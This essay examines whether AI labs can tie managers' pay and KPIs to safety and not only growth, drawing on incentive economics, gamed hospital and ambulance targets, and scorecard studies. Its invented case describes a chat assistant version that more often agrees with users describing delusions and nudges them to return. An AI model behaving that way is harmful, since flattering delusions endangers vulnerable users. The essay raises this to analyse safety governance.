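# Can AI labs build internal metrics that reward safety instead of growth?

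## How a number inside a company turns into a decision

AI labs are the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Like most large companies, they manage their staff partly with key performance indicators (KPIs), which are numbers an organisation tracks to judge how well a person, a team or the whole company is doing. An AI lab has many KPIs for growth, such as its daily user count, its monthly revenue and the price investors put on its shares.

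Safety is harder to measure than growth. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company handles severe risks under California and European law, covers cyberattacks, attacks and accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, manipulation of the public, and loss of human control over a model. Severe harm there includes an incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A lab can't guide its decisions by counting such incidents, because it hopes never to have one. It has to measure something else, such as the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses, and trust that the danger falls as that share rises.

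An internal safety metric is a count of this kind that a company treats in some of the ways it already treats user numbers, such as by setting a target for it, covering it in regular reviews, or tying pay to it. Whether the metric changes what the lab releases depends on the steps between the count and the decision.

### One team, one number

Suppose a team of thirty people runs a lab's chat assistant for phones. Their KPI is weekly users, the number of people who send the assistant at least one message in seven days. Software does the counting, but somebody chose the definition. That choice matters because a person who asks for one recipe and a person who talks to the assistant for nine hours a day each add one to the total.

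In January the head of product sets a target for the assistant to grow from 40 million weekly users to 50 million by the end of December. Every Monday the team looks at a chart of planned and actual users. Every quarter the product manager, who decides what the team builds and in what order, has to explain any gap between the two to senior executives. Much of the pressure comes from these meetings, long before any money is paid. An engineer who wants two weeks for a project will get them more easily if the project is likely to increase weekly users.

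The product manager's year-end bonus depends partly on whether the team reached 50 million users. His promotion also depends partly on it, though less formally, because a promotion committee wants results it can check, and a gain of ten million users is easy to check.

In September, with weekly users at 46 million, the team has to decide whether to launch a new version of the assistant. This version ends its replies with a question and sends a reminder to anyone who has stayed away for two days. In a trial it raised weekly use by 3%, which across all users would be about 1.4 million people, a third of what the team still needs to reach its target. A safety evaluator, whose job is to test whether a model has dangerous abilities or behaves in unwanted ways, found in the same trial that the new version agreed more often with users who described delusions. She asks for six weeks to fix it. Weekly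 use has a target, a deadline and a bonus attached to it, while her finding is only written up in a document, so the team can launch on time without anyone having to decide that delusions don't matter.

### Who responds to which reward

Product managers are rewarded most directly through bonuses and promotions, while chief executives are usually rewarded mainly with equity, which is pay in shares or rights to shares. The value of that equity rises and falls with the company's valuation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, earned $18 million in 2025, mostly in stock (Stanciuc, *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year*, 2026).

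A chief executive also answers to a board and to the law. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its planned public share sale, describes a legal duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and the public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board. The same filing estimates a price of $70 to $78 a share. Once the shares trade, everyone at the company will be able to follow the price by the minute, but there will be no similar way to check how well the company is balancing these interests.

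Researchers often hold equity too, but computing power limits their work from week to week. Training and testing large models takes specialised chips, and a team cannot run its experiments unless the lab's leaders give it some, however well the company pays it. OpenAI publicly promised 20% of its then-available computing power to Superalignment, its team for keeping control of AI systems more capable than people. Fortune (2024) reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI never kept the promise and that its leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. More recently, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, safety monitoring has added about 20% to the computing that OpenAI's model development takes. That computing is used to watch the models that other teams are building, so a lab can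 devote a lot of it to monitoring while its safety researchers still wait for chips.

What researchers work on also depends on what the company gains from it. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They classed 39% as work on using human feedback better in training, which also makes chatbots more helpful to customers. They found no papers on the risks of several AI systems interacting, and none on limiting the damage from a system that its developer cannot trust. The count leaves out unpublished work, and some problems may have been readier to be studied than others at the time. Still, the pattern fits the three corporate incentives that Delaney and colleagues considered: reputation, regulation and a more useful product.

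A safety evaluator has little say over anyone's pay or access to chips, but she can influence whether a model is approved for release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* is organized around three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. Under the company's governance framework, staff run tests before deployment that approximate whether a model has reached a higher tier of risk. OpenAI considers the results alongside evidence from outside experts and from people who deliberately attack the safeguards. A Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and if the remaining risk is above the acceptable level, OpenAI commits not to deploy the model without further safeguards to reduce it.

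Such a rule is a gate, a condition that a product must meet before release, whatever its other merits. With a gate, the invented lab would not weigh the six-week delay against user numbers. But employees of the company that wants to launch the assistant would still have to judge whether it had met the condition.

### The case for measuring safety, and the case for doubt

The argument for building safety metrics is that people tend to neglect what nobody measures. If the invented team reviews weekly users every Monday and never reviews the evaluator's test, the test will get less of the team's time even if everyone cares about it, because engineers work on whatever the next review covers. A lab that declines to measure safety because the available measures are poor will still make decisions using its growth measures.

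The argument for doubt is that people game whatever is measured, raising the number without improving what it stands for. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the general principle that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it to control people's behaviour. *An Evaluation of Alternatives for Providing Care to Veterans* recounts how staff at the Phoenix hospital for US veterans put more than 1,400 patients on a secret waiting list that hid the real delays. Government inspectors found 28 cases of clinically significant delay there, with six associated deaths, and concluded that an emphasis on goals tied to financial incentives had produced a misleading picture of veterans' access to care.

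British ambulance services provide evidence for both arguments. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) compares the four countries of the UK, which all had a target of reaching 75% of possibly life-threatening calls within eight minutes. Only England attached consequences to it. From 2002 to 2005, each English ambulance trust, the local body that runs the service, received a yearly rating of zero to three stars. Officials publicly named trusts with no stars as failing, and the chief executives of those trusts risked losing their jobs. Three English trusts met the target in 2000–01, before the ratings, and 26 out of 31 met it in 2004–05. Services in the other three countries continued to reach fewer than 60% of possibly life-threatening calls in time, on average. The English ratings had no eight-minute target for less urgent calls,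 and the share of those calls reached within eight minutes hardly rose.

Staff in around a third of English trusts had also "corrected" response times by hand, which inspectors detected by looking for an unnatural number of arrivals just inside eight minutes. These corrections added at most 6 percentage points, while reported gains were as high as 20, so altered times cannot explain the largest improvements. Bevan and Hamblin worried more that trusts defined life-threatening calls differently. The share of emergency calls classed as life-threatening varied fivefold between trusts, which left it unclear what meeting the target meant. They also doubted that the faster times had saved as many lives as the government had said was possible, up to 1,800 a year.

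### Four questions for any safety measure

Safety engineers distinguish lagging indicators, which count harm or failures that have already happened, from leading indicators, which measure the condition of the safeguards beforehand. For the invented team, a lagging indicator would be complaints from families of users whom the assistant encouraged in a delusion, and a leading indicator would be the share of new versions that went through the evaluator's test before launch. HSE's *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide for chemical plants from Britain's workplace safety regulator, recommends setting one of each for every critical safeguard. A company that counts only failures learns of a weakness after something has gone wrong, and how bad the outcome is often depends on chance.

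Hopkins argued in *Thinking about process safety indicators* (2009) that the line between leading and lagging indicators is less clear than those definitions suggest. If one filter lets a dangerous request through and a second filter stops it, the event counts as a lagging indicator under HSE's definition because a safeguard failed in use, even though nobody was harmed.

Even an accurate number can fail to measure what matters. *Space, place and (waiting) time* reports that English hospitals shortened their longest waits partly by treating the patients who had waited longest before others with more urgent needs. Hospitals could do this without falsifying any records.

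It matters who produces the number. The ambulance trusts timed themselves, and if the invented product team chooses the conversations for the delusion test, it can choose easy ones, perhaps without meaning to. Some labs have begun to bring in outside assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as independent assessors of its models' behavior and of its safeguards and monitoring, with protocols for conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

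A safety metric's influence on decisions depends partly on how much pay is tied to it, compared with growth. Say the lab turns the evaluator's finding into a KPI that the assistant should endorse a delusion in fewer than 1% of test conversations, and ties a tenth of the product manager's bonus to it. If his bonus can reach $50,000, the safety measure is worth up to $5,000 to him. If he also holds $600,000 in shares, a 1% rise in the share price is worth $6,000. A single launch seldom moves a large company's valuation that far, so the other nine tenths of his bonus probably matter more to him from month to month than his shares do. For a chief executive with a hundred times as many shares, the same 1% rise would be worth $600,000, so a $5,000 safety bonus would be negligible.

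Managers can also act on a number because it affects their reputation. In a controlled experiment in Wisconsin that Bevan and Hamblin describe, hospitals whose quality scores were made public made significantly greater efforts to improve than hospitals whose scores went only to their managers. Managers acted because they did not want to look bad, even though the public scores did not shift patients between hospitals.

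Much of the time the safety number will not conflict with growth, since a safer assistant is often a better product, and in those months almost any scheme will appear to work. At the invented lab, the two conflict in September, and the lab could respond by loosening the target. After the Welsh ambulance service kept missing its 75% target, it was given a milestone of 65%, and a year later one of 60%, and it missed those too. The lab could likewise raise the permitted rate on its delusion test from 1% to 2%, launch on time, and let the product manager report in December that he had met both of his targets.

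## Why people paid on a measure neglect what it leaves out

The hypothetical product manager could be careful and still leave the evaluator's finding for later. He has a fixed number of engineers and weeks, and his bonus rises with more users but not with a safer assistant. The management scholar Steven Kerr described this pattern in a 1975 article, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, which he updated twenty years later (Kerr, 1995). He argued that organisations often reward one kind of behaviour while hoping for another, and that they tend to get what they reward.

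One of his cases is an American insurance company that wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately and judged accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Underpaid customers complained, but overpaid ones usually kept quiet, so new employees soon learned to pay whenever they were in doubt. The yearly raise was 5% for outstanding work, 4% for ordinary work and 3% for gross negligence, which gave employees little reason to take more care. But they could lose the whole raise if they were absent or late three times in six months, so the company got good attendance instead of the good work it hoped for.

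Kerr blamed such failures partly on managers' fondness for simple, objective numbers, and partly on the fact that some parts of a job are much easier to see than others. He also suspected hypocrisy in some cases, where the people setting the rewards were getting the behaviour they really wanted. If an AI lab's leaders care only about growth, whatever they say in public, a better bonus formula will not help, because they have no reason to adopt it. Economists who study incentives mostly consider an employer who really wants two things from workers but gets only one.

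### A manager with two tasks

Kerr's examples do not show how large a reward for safety would have to be, but the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom supplied a way to work it out in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). They modelled an employer who wants several things from an employee, cannot see how hard the employee works on each, and can base pay only on measured results. They had in mind a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to drill the basic skills in the tests instead of encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. A stronger reward produces more work in a model with a single task, but with several tasks it also draws attention away from whatever earns less.

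A simple case of their model shows how this happens. The product manager puts an amount of effort *g* into growth and an amount *s* into safety. The company pays him α for each unit of growth effort and β for each unit of safety effort, and for the moment it can measure both perfectly. The effort costs him something in time and strain:

cost = ½(g² + s²) + kgs

The squares make each extra unit of effort on a task harder than the one before. The number *k*, between 0 and 1 here, measures how much the two tasks compete. If both need the same engineers in the same weeks, *k* is high, and each unit of safety work gets harder as he does more for growth.

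He chooses *g* and *s* to make his pay minus this cost, αg + βs − ½(g² + s²) − kgs, as large as possible. That means adding effort to each task until the last unit costs him as much as it earns. The last unit of growth effort costs g + ks and the last unit of safety effort costs s + kg, so he stops where

α = g + ks and β = s + kg.

The first equation gives g = α − ks. Putting that into the second gives β = s + kα − k²s, and therefore

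s = (β − kα) / (1 − k²).

Effort cannot be negative, so the manager does no safety work unless the reward for it, β, is greater than kα. If he does only growth work, he puts in α units of it, and his first unit of safety work would then cost him kα.

With *k* at 0.5, four pairs of rewards give these results:

| Growth reward α | Safety reward β | Growth effort g | Safety effort s |
|---|---|---|---|
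| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

In the first row, the lab could truthfully say that it pays its managers for safety, but it would get no safety work. A small bonus for social or environmental goals would have the same result. Raising the safety reward, β, to 0.8 increases safety effort to 0.4. The lab can get the same safety effort with a safety reward of only 0.5 if it also cuts the growth reward to 0.4. But growth effort is then 0.2 instead of 0.8, which is a good reason to expect companies to try raising the safety reward first.

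Holmstrom and Milgrom pointed out that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by reducing the rewards for tasks that compete with it. If nobody can measure the task, the employer can only reduce the competing rewards, and they showed that the best contract may then have no performance pay at all. Their example is a builder remodelling a house, whose punctuality is easier to measure than their attention to detail. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, and each hour spent on one is an hour lost to the other, the homeowner's best choice is to pay a fixed fee.

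*Multitasking at work* (Bartel, 2017), a review of field studies, describes an international law firm that tried something close to the third row of the table. The firm had paid its partners solely on the hours they billed to clients, so they had little reason to train junior lawyers or share work with them. It then cut the commission on billed hours and added a bonus for other activities. Partners billed significantly fewer hours and spent significantly more time on the other work. Because the firm made both changes at once, this case cannot show how much each contributed.

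The amount of safety work people do depends heavily on *k*. If safety work and growth work did not compete, *k* would be zero, and a safety reward of 0.2 would produce 0.2 units of safety effort however large the growth reward was. If each made the other easier, *k* would be negative, and rewarding growth alone would produce some safety work. Research on human feedback may be an example, since it also makes chatbots more useful to customers. The evaluator's six-week delay does compete with growth, because the team could have spent those weeks adding users.

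Field studies find that rewards often, but not always, shift effort toward what is measured. Bartel reports that when the US government began publishing some of its quality measures for nursing homes in 2002, the published measures improved and the unpublished ones got significantly worse. In an experiment at five Chinese electronics manufacturers, bonuses for output raised production, but they also raised the defect rate among workers whose base pay was a flat hourly wage. Workers already paid per item showed no such trade-off. The researchers suggested that these workers may already have been producing about as much as they could.

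### What luck does to a safety bonus

A lab could set β very high to encourage more safety work, but safety measures depend partly on luck. If the product manager's bonus depends on how many serious incidents occur in a year, a careful manager may have one while a careless manager has none. Most people dislike having much of their pay depend on chance, so a company has to offer them a higher salary to accept it.

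In Holmström and Milgrom's model, this risk costs ½rβ²σ², where *r* is how strongly the manager dislikes risk and σ² is how much the measure varies by chance. Because β is squared, raising it from 0.2 to 0.8 makes the risk sixteen times as costly.

*Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons 2001), a survey of this research, gives a formula for the best reward for a person with only one task. If a unit of effort is worth 1 to the company and effort gets harder at the rate assumed for the product manager, the best reward is 1/(1 + rσ²). This equals 1 when the measure is perfectly accurate and 0.2 when it is noisy enough that rσ² is 4.

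A safety reward of 0.2 would be sensible for someone who worked only on safety, but it gets no safety work from a product manager who also earns a growth reward of 1, as the first row of the table shows. The lab would have to raise the safety reward above 0.5 to get any, and by then it would already be paying for a good deal of risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe this as a fixed cost of giving someone an incentive for a task, and its size depends on what else that person does. This is one reason a lab might give the safety work to somebody else.

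### Effort that goes into the number

Luck can change a safety score, but a manager can also improve it without doing real safety work, for instance by choosing milder conversations for the delusion test. George Baker in 1992, and Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie in 1994, analysed pay based on measures that do not match what the employer values. Gibbons gives a simple version where the employee does not mind risk and the tasks do not compete for attention, so only the mismatch causes problems.

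Suppose one unit of repair work makes the assistant one unit safer and raises its test score by one point, while one unit of work on the test itself raises the score by two points without making the assistant safer. Doing *n* units of either kind takes effort that the manager values at *n*²/2. If the company pays him *b* per point, he will do *b* units of repair work and 2*b* units of work on the test. The assistant becomes *b* units safer, but its score rises by 5*b* points. Four fifths of the reported improvement therefore reflects no gain in safety, whatever the size of the bonus.

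A higher bonus produces more repair work but also more wasted effort. The best balance is a bonus of 0.2 per point, compared with 1 for a measure that only repair work could raise. At 0.2, the score rises by a full point and safety by a fifth of a point. The lab should pay less for a score that is easy to game, even though less repair work then gets done.

Gibbons, following later work by Baker, explains that a measure that has gone up and down with the thing it stands for can still be a poor basis for pay. A division's profits and its parent company's share price may rise and fall together because both follow the business cycle, yet a manager paid on this year's profits may neglect anything that pays off later. At an AI lab, complaints about the assistant and actual harm to users would probably both increase as more people used it, but a manager with a bonus for fewer complaints could earn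 it by making the complaint form harder to find.

In another case from Gibbons, the food company H.J. Heinz paid its division managers a bonus only if earnings had risen since the previous year. The managers produced steady earnings growth by changing the dates of shipments and paying for services they had not yet received, at some cost to the company.

### English hospitals and ambulances

The English health targets of the early 2000s led to neglect and manipulation, but also to what looked like large improvements. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) compared hospital waiting times in England with those in the rest of the UK, which had no similar star ratings.

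Some of the differences were large. By the end of March 2003, English hospitals reported that almost none of the patients waiting for a planned admission had waited more than a year. The share was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. The share of patients who stayed in English emergency departments beyond the four-hour limit fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004, although more people were coming in.

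In the ambulance trusts that "corrected" their response times, the spike in the records at eight minutes strongly suggests that staff recorded journeys of eight to nine minutes as taking less than eight. There were also strong allegations that some trusts had moved ambulance depots from the countryside into towns, where crews could reach more people within eight minutes. Such moves would have made some responses actually faster, but rural patients would have waited longer.

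Emergency departments were measured on the share of patients they dealt with within four hours. Doctors reported in surveys that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring performance. Some hospitals made patients wait in ambulances outside until staff were confident of treating them within four hours. In 2004–05 the official share of patients dealt with in time was 96%, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey said they had been. Two years earlier 69% had said so, which suggests that waits had become shorter, though by less than the official figures implied.

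One major hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Its incident records showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and the true number was probably higher. Staff did not have to falsify anything to meet the target, because they could move appointments from patients who did not count towards it to patients who did. The product manager in the first row of the table similarly puts all his effort into growth.

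Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the overall improvement was real, because nobody had systematically audited the data. In the studies they cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed a target. Those studies were partial, and some relied on chance discoveries, so the figures are a poor guide to how common gaming was across the health service.

### Whether pay weakens conscience

In the two-task example, a manager with no reward for safety does no safety work. Many real managers would do some, because they do not want to hurt anyone. Kerr accepted that some employees care about doing a job well without any reward, though he thought an employer who had them was merely lucky. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assumed that people will do a certain amount of work willingly and divide it as the employer asks. In their builder example, even a small payment for punctuality stops the builder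 from dividing the work that way, because every hour then earns more when spent on finishing on time.

Other researchers worry that payment changes how people think about an obligation. Gneezy and Rustichini tested this in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), a study of ten Israeli day-care centres where parents sometimes collected their children late. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres began to fine parents who came more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals rose and settled at about twice their earlier level. When the centres dropped the fine weeks later, the number did not come back down. One explanation is that parents had felt bad about keeping the teachers waiting, but the fine led them to see lateness as a service they could buy.

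A small safety bonus could have a similar effect at an AI lab. A manager who used to think it wrong to launch before the evaluator had finished might start to think of an early launch as something that costs him $5,000. The day-care study is limited evidence for this, since the people fined were customers rather than managers earning a bonus. The fine was also small, and a much larger one might well have made the parents punctual.

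Bevan and Hood describe a slower way that staff in organisations with targets become less honest. Some staff report their own failures, and others make an honest effort and do not adjust the figures. If colleagues who do adjust them get better ratings and keep their jobs, the honest staff see that honesty puts them at a disadvantage, and some of them begin to adjust figures too.

The English results are also the best reply to this objection. If rewards and threats had mainly destroyed people's sense of duty, waiting times in England should have become worse than in Wales or Scotland, but they became much shorter. Still, lost goodwill would most likely show up in work without a target, such as the follow-up eye appointments, and there is little data on that work.

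Simple jobs provide clearer evidence that pay can work. In the 1990s the American company Safelite began paying workers for each windshield they installed, and within a year productivity had risen by more than 40%. Quality fell, Bartel reports, and the company responded by requiring installers to repair their defective work before taking new jobs. That fix depended on being able to identify the defective windshields. A lab may not find out for months that an assistant was encouraging people's delusions, and by then the manager who launched it may have moved to another team.

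### What the model leaves out

In the two-task example, the manager earns the same amount for every unit of effort. But real bonuses often depend on reaching a target by a date, and his depends on reaching 50 million users by December. Once he is sure of reaching that target, further growth earns him nothing extra that year, while just before the deadline one more user may decide whether he gets the bonus. Bartel describes a software company whose salespeople earned higher commission rates as their sales for the quarter grew. A large share of deals closed on the last day of the quarter, often at bigger discounts, and this timing cost the company 6–8% of its revenue.

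In the example, the lab can also lower α whenever it likes. A lab can do this with a product manager's bonus, but it has much less control over the shares he already owns. For a chief executive paid mostly in shares, even a large cash bonus for safety could be less than kα.

Much of what motivates people at work is not formula-based pay. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008), a chapter on management control, criticises accounting researchers for reducing Kerr's idea of a reward system to bonus plans and overlooking the other ways companies influence behaviour. For instance, managers can judge an employee's work as a whole, including parts that no number measures. Such judgements take a lot of time, and Bartel warns that employees may put effort into pleasing the people who judge them.

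Holmstrom and Milgrom argued that an employer who cannot measure performance well should rely more on rules about what employees may do, and they saw the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a reasonable response to this problem. They also found that an employer who can divide the work should give the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong rewards, and the hard-to-measure tasks to another, with weak rewards.

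An AI lab that keeps its safety evaluators apart from its product teams follows this advice. The evaluator then loses nothing by spending six weeks on a problem, and the lab doesn't need to offer her a bonus large enough to compete with the rewards for user growth. But Holmström and Milgrom's result assumes that the two people can do their tasks separately, and the September launch is a single decision. If the product manager makes it, his rewards will still influence it more than hers, unless the lab requires her approval to launch.

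## Balanced scorecards and how their weights work in practice

If the lab leaves the September launch to the product manager, it can still change what his bonus depends on. Many companies that wanted managers to care about more than profit have used a balanced scorecard, a set of financial and non-financial measures for judging performance.

Robert Kaplan, an accounting professor at Harvard, and David Norton, a consultant, developed the balanced scorecard with a group of companies in a study that ended in December 1990. They presented it in the *Harvard Business Review* in early 1992. The name refers to a balance between short-term and long-term objectives, financial and non-financial measures, lagging and leading indicators, and external and internal views of performance (Kaplan and Norton, 1996, *The balanced scorecard*). Kaplan later wrote in *Conceptual Foundations of the Balanced Scorecard*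 that the project concerned companies that depended heavily on intangible assets. Staff skills and customer loyalty are such assets, and a company can run them down for years before its profits fall.

Kaplan and Norton sorted measures into four groups they called perspectives. For the team that runs the chat assistant, the financial perspective might include subscription revenue, and the customer perspective might include satisfaction ratings. Internal processes would cover how well the team does its work, such as how quickly it repairs faults. Learning and growth would cover what the team needs for the future, such as training for its engineers. The evaluator's delusion test would probably go under internal processes.

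However, companies usually put non-financial measures on a scorecard because they expect them to predict profit. In this literature, a "leading indicator" is an early sign of financial results, whereas safety engineers use the term for an early sign of an accident. Meyer argued in *Rethinking Performance Measurement* (2002) that an ideal system would drop any non-financial measure that had not been shown to predict financial results, except for "must-dos" that a firm tracks for regulation, ethics or security. Pay would depend only on financial results and their proven predictors. By that standard, the lab would keep the delusion test on the scorecard but not base bonuses on it, unless it could show that a safer assistant earned more money.

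### From an instrument panel to a bonus

Kaplan and Norton compared managers to pilots, who watch several instruments at once. Meyer, a management scholar at the Wharton School, thought the comparison was a good argument for measuring several things. Across large numbers of firms, profitability, market share, customer satisfaction and efficiency are only weakly correlated, and sometimes negatively, so no single measure can substitute for the others.

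Pay makes this harder, because somebody has to turn all of a manager's scores into one bonus. In an exchange with Norton that Meyer reprints, Kaplan himself suggested that companies try out the measures for several months, or even a year, before linking them to pay, because "compensation is such a powerful lever". Meyer thought this advice too narrow, because even with the right measures, a company would have to decide how much of one kind of performance makes up for a lack of another.

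Companies also tend to measure too many things. Meyer thought that about three financial and three non-financial measures would be ideal, but he found that firms commonly had fifty or sixty at the top level, and one list had ninety. If a $50,000 bonus depended equally on sixty measures, the delusion test would determine about $830 of it.

### Sum, product and gate

Suppose the lab uses only two scores, with growth carrying 80% of the bonus and safety 20%. Each score is a percentage of its target. In a year when growth reaches 150% of target and safety scores zero, the usual method, a weighted sum, gives

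0.8 × 150% + 0.2 × 0% = 120%.

The manager gets a fifth more than his target bonus in a year when he fails completely on safety. And a 20% weight is high by current standards. Nelson Mullins (2025), an American law firm, cites a Harvard Law School report that put the typical weight of environmental, social and governance measures in annual bonuses at 5% to 15% among S&P 500 companies.

In the two-task model, if the tasks compete as strongly as in the earlier example, an 80/20 split would produce no safety work. If raising either score by a point took the same effort, safety would need more than a third of the weight before the manager did any safety work.

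The lab could instead multiply the two scores. A growth score of 150% times a safety score of zero is zero, so the manager gets no bonus. A gate has the same effect here. For example, the lab could pay the weighted sum only if safety reaches 80% of its target.

The table shows the bonus under each rule, as a percentage of the target bonus:

| Growth score | Safety score | Weighted sum | Product | Gate at 80%, then weighted sum |
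|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150% | 0% | 120% | 0% | 0% |
| 150% | 79% | 135.8% | 118.5% | 0% |
| 150% | 80% | 136% | 120% | 136% |
| 150% | 100% | 140% | 150% | 140% |
| 50% | 100% | 60% | 50% | 60% |

Both the product and the gate stop strong growth from making up for a complete failure on safety, but they also pay a manager much more for reporting a slightly better safety score. If the target bonus is $50,000, raising the safety score from 79% to 80% in a year of 150% growth earns the manager $100 under the weighted sum, $750 under the product, and $68,000 under the gate.

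To get that extra point, he could ask the evaluator to rerun the test on a new sample of conversations. If an assistant that should fail has a 20% chance of passing any one run, and the runs are independent, it has a 67% chance of passing at least one of five. The evaluator would also know that a score of 79% would cost her colleague his whole bonus, and perhaps cost his thirty staff theirs.

Like the target for weekly users, a gate gives the manager little reason to improve once he is sure of passing. If by October he can no longer reach the pass mark by December, he has no financial reason to do more safety work that year. Multiplying the scores avoids this sharp step, but it makes safety worth less when growth is poor. At 50% growth, an extra point of safety earns him $250 instead of $750, even though a team that is missing its growth target may be the most tempted to cut corners.

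A company can make multiplying the scores less severe by using the weights as exponents, so that the bonus is growth to the power 0.8 times safety to the power 0.2. With growth at 150%, a safety score of 50% would pay about 120% of the target bonus, and a safety score of 10% would still pay about 87%. Only a safety score very close to zero would cost the manager most of his bonus.

### A bank manager who had to pass

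Citibank's California branches had a scorecard with a rule much like a gate. The bank rated managers below par, at par or above par, with bonuses of zero, 15% or 30%, and managers could be above par overall only if they were at least at par on every part of the scorecard. *Management Accounting and Control* (Khan, 2007), a set of lecture notes for business students at MIT, discusses a branch manager in the financial district of Los Angeles whose profits were about 19% above plan but whose customer satisfaction scores were poor.

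In two quarters, the area manager rated the branch manager at par on customer satisfaction despite his poor scores. Khan presents this as an example of a rigid scale leading managers to break the rules. He considers a more innocent explanation, that customers marked the branch down for cash machines and phone services it did not control, but points out that this should have affected every branch. The area manager had 31 branches, so one branch's poor satisfaction scores would have had little effect on her results, and Khan suspects that her own performance measures gave her a reason to overlook them.

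Khan advised stating the weights openly, replacing the three ratings with a continuous scale, and paying part of each bonus later so that one unusually profitable quarter counted for less. For this manager, he suggested an overall rating above par and a bonus of 20% instead of 30%. That seems fair for one person, but it overrides the rule as soon as a profitable manager fails it. If an AI lab did the same for a successful product manager, other managers would learn that they could negotiate over the safety requirement.

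A branch manager can save money on service, win a promotion and leave a successor to deal with the lost customers, much as a product manager can change teams before any harm comes to light. Khan notes that branch managers can do this more easily where customers come and go, because poor service takes longer to affect revenue. The continuous scale he recommends would reduce the pressure around a pass mark but would not reveal the damage any sooner.

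### A bank that let supervisors choose the weights

A company can have supervisors judge the scorecard as a whole instead of using a formula. Christopher Ittner, David Larcker and Marshall Meyer studied a bonus plan of this kind at a large retail bank they called Global Financial Services. They followed the plan over several years and tested which measures affected supervisors' decisions. Their 2003 paper, *Subjectivity and the weighting of performance measures*, is probably the best-known evidence on how scorecard weights work in practice.

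Supervisors at the bank gave financial measures more weight than non-financial ones. According to a summary by the accounting professor James Martin, they also ignored some measures on the scorecard, used factors that were not on it, and changed their criteria from one period to the next. Managers complained of favouritism, and the bank eventually abandoned the scorecard. Ittner, Larcker and Meyer reported that it switched to basing pay on revenue alone.

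The supervisors gave more weight to measures with targets than to measures without them. They did not give more weight to the non-financial measures that better predicted financial results. An AI lab could therefore make a safety measure count for more by giving it a target, though this study cannot show how much difference that would make at another company.

This was one bank, and its supervisors were judging sales and service, which are much easier to observe than the risk of a rare disaster. Still, the scorecard was meant to make supervisors look beyond financial results, and they kept relying mostly on them. If safety is harder to judge than customer service, supervisors at an AI lab could well find it even easier to neglect.

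### Formula against judgment

Meyer argued in his book that if a company combines its measures with a formula, people will game the formula, and if it combines them by judgment, people will not understand how their performance affects their pay. In a 2003 article that Martin also summarises, Ittner and Larcker warned that non-financial measures are at least as open to manipulation as financial ones.

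A formula can also give a safety measure less influence than its stated weight suggests. Suppose growth scores range from 50% to 150% across a lab's teams, while safety scores range only from 95% to 105%. If the formula weights growth at 80% and safety at 20%, two managers' bonuses can differ by up to 80 percentage points because of growth, but by only 2 because of safety. Meyer argued that performance measures often lose variation with use, until they no longer separate good performance from bad. Safety scores might bunch together because every team has become safer or because every team has learned to pass the test, and the scores alone would not show which.

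The main argument for judgment is that supervisors can correct a flawed measure. Gibbs, Merchant and colleagues (2004), in *Determinants and effects of subjectivity in incentives*, surveyed 526 department managers at 250 car dealerships and found signs that firms used discretionary bonuses to compensate for weaknesses in their quantitative measures. Woods found a similar pattern among 111 managers at a large internal audit organisation. Supervisors there could adjust objective scores up or down, and they tended to adjust the ones they thought were incomplete, noisy or impossible to verify. Woods found that this discretion had drawbacks as well as benefits.

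Safety scores often have these faults. A supervisor who knows the delusion test used unusually mild conversations can mark down a team that passed it easily, but can also mark up a team whose launch brought in two million users.

Objective data can help supervisors judge employees' work. A German retail bank gave supervisors in some branches data on how much profit each employee brought in, while other branches went without it. According to *Multitasking and Subjective Performance Evaluations*, the data raised both effort and profits. In the paper's formal model, supervisors who have to gather information themselves reward good work less strongly, especially when they oversee many people, and their assessments push employees towards the more profitable tasks. The bank was measuring profit, so the experiment doesn't show that a safety score would have the same effect, but it does suggest that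 a lab relying on supervisors' judgment should still give them regular safety data.

The choice between formula and judgment depends on which failure is easier to catch. An outsider can check a formula's weights and inspect the test results behind them, as inspectors did with ambulance times in England, but it is much harder to check whether a supervisor has given safety no weight. A lab that worries mainly about growth crowding out safety therefore has good reason to fix a minimum weight for safety and let supervisors change a safety score only to lower it, when they have evidence that it is too high. This would not stop gaming, but it would prevent supervisors from using their discretion to excuse a poor safety result.

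### Whether scorecards improve results

Stan Davis and Tom Albright's 2004 study, *An investigation of the effect of Balanced Scorecard implementation on financial performance*, compared branches of a single bank. Branches that used the scorecard did better on a key financial measure than branches that did not. Because all the branches belonged to the same bank, differences between companies cannot explain the gap. But the branches that used the scorecard were not chosen at random, so they may have differed from the others in other ways, such as the quality of their managers.

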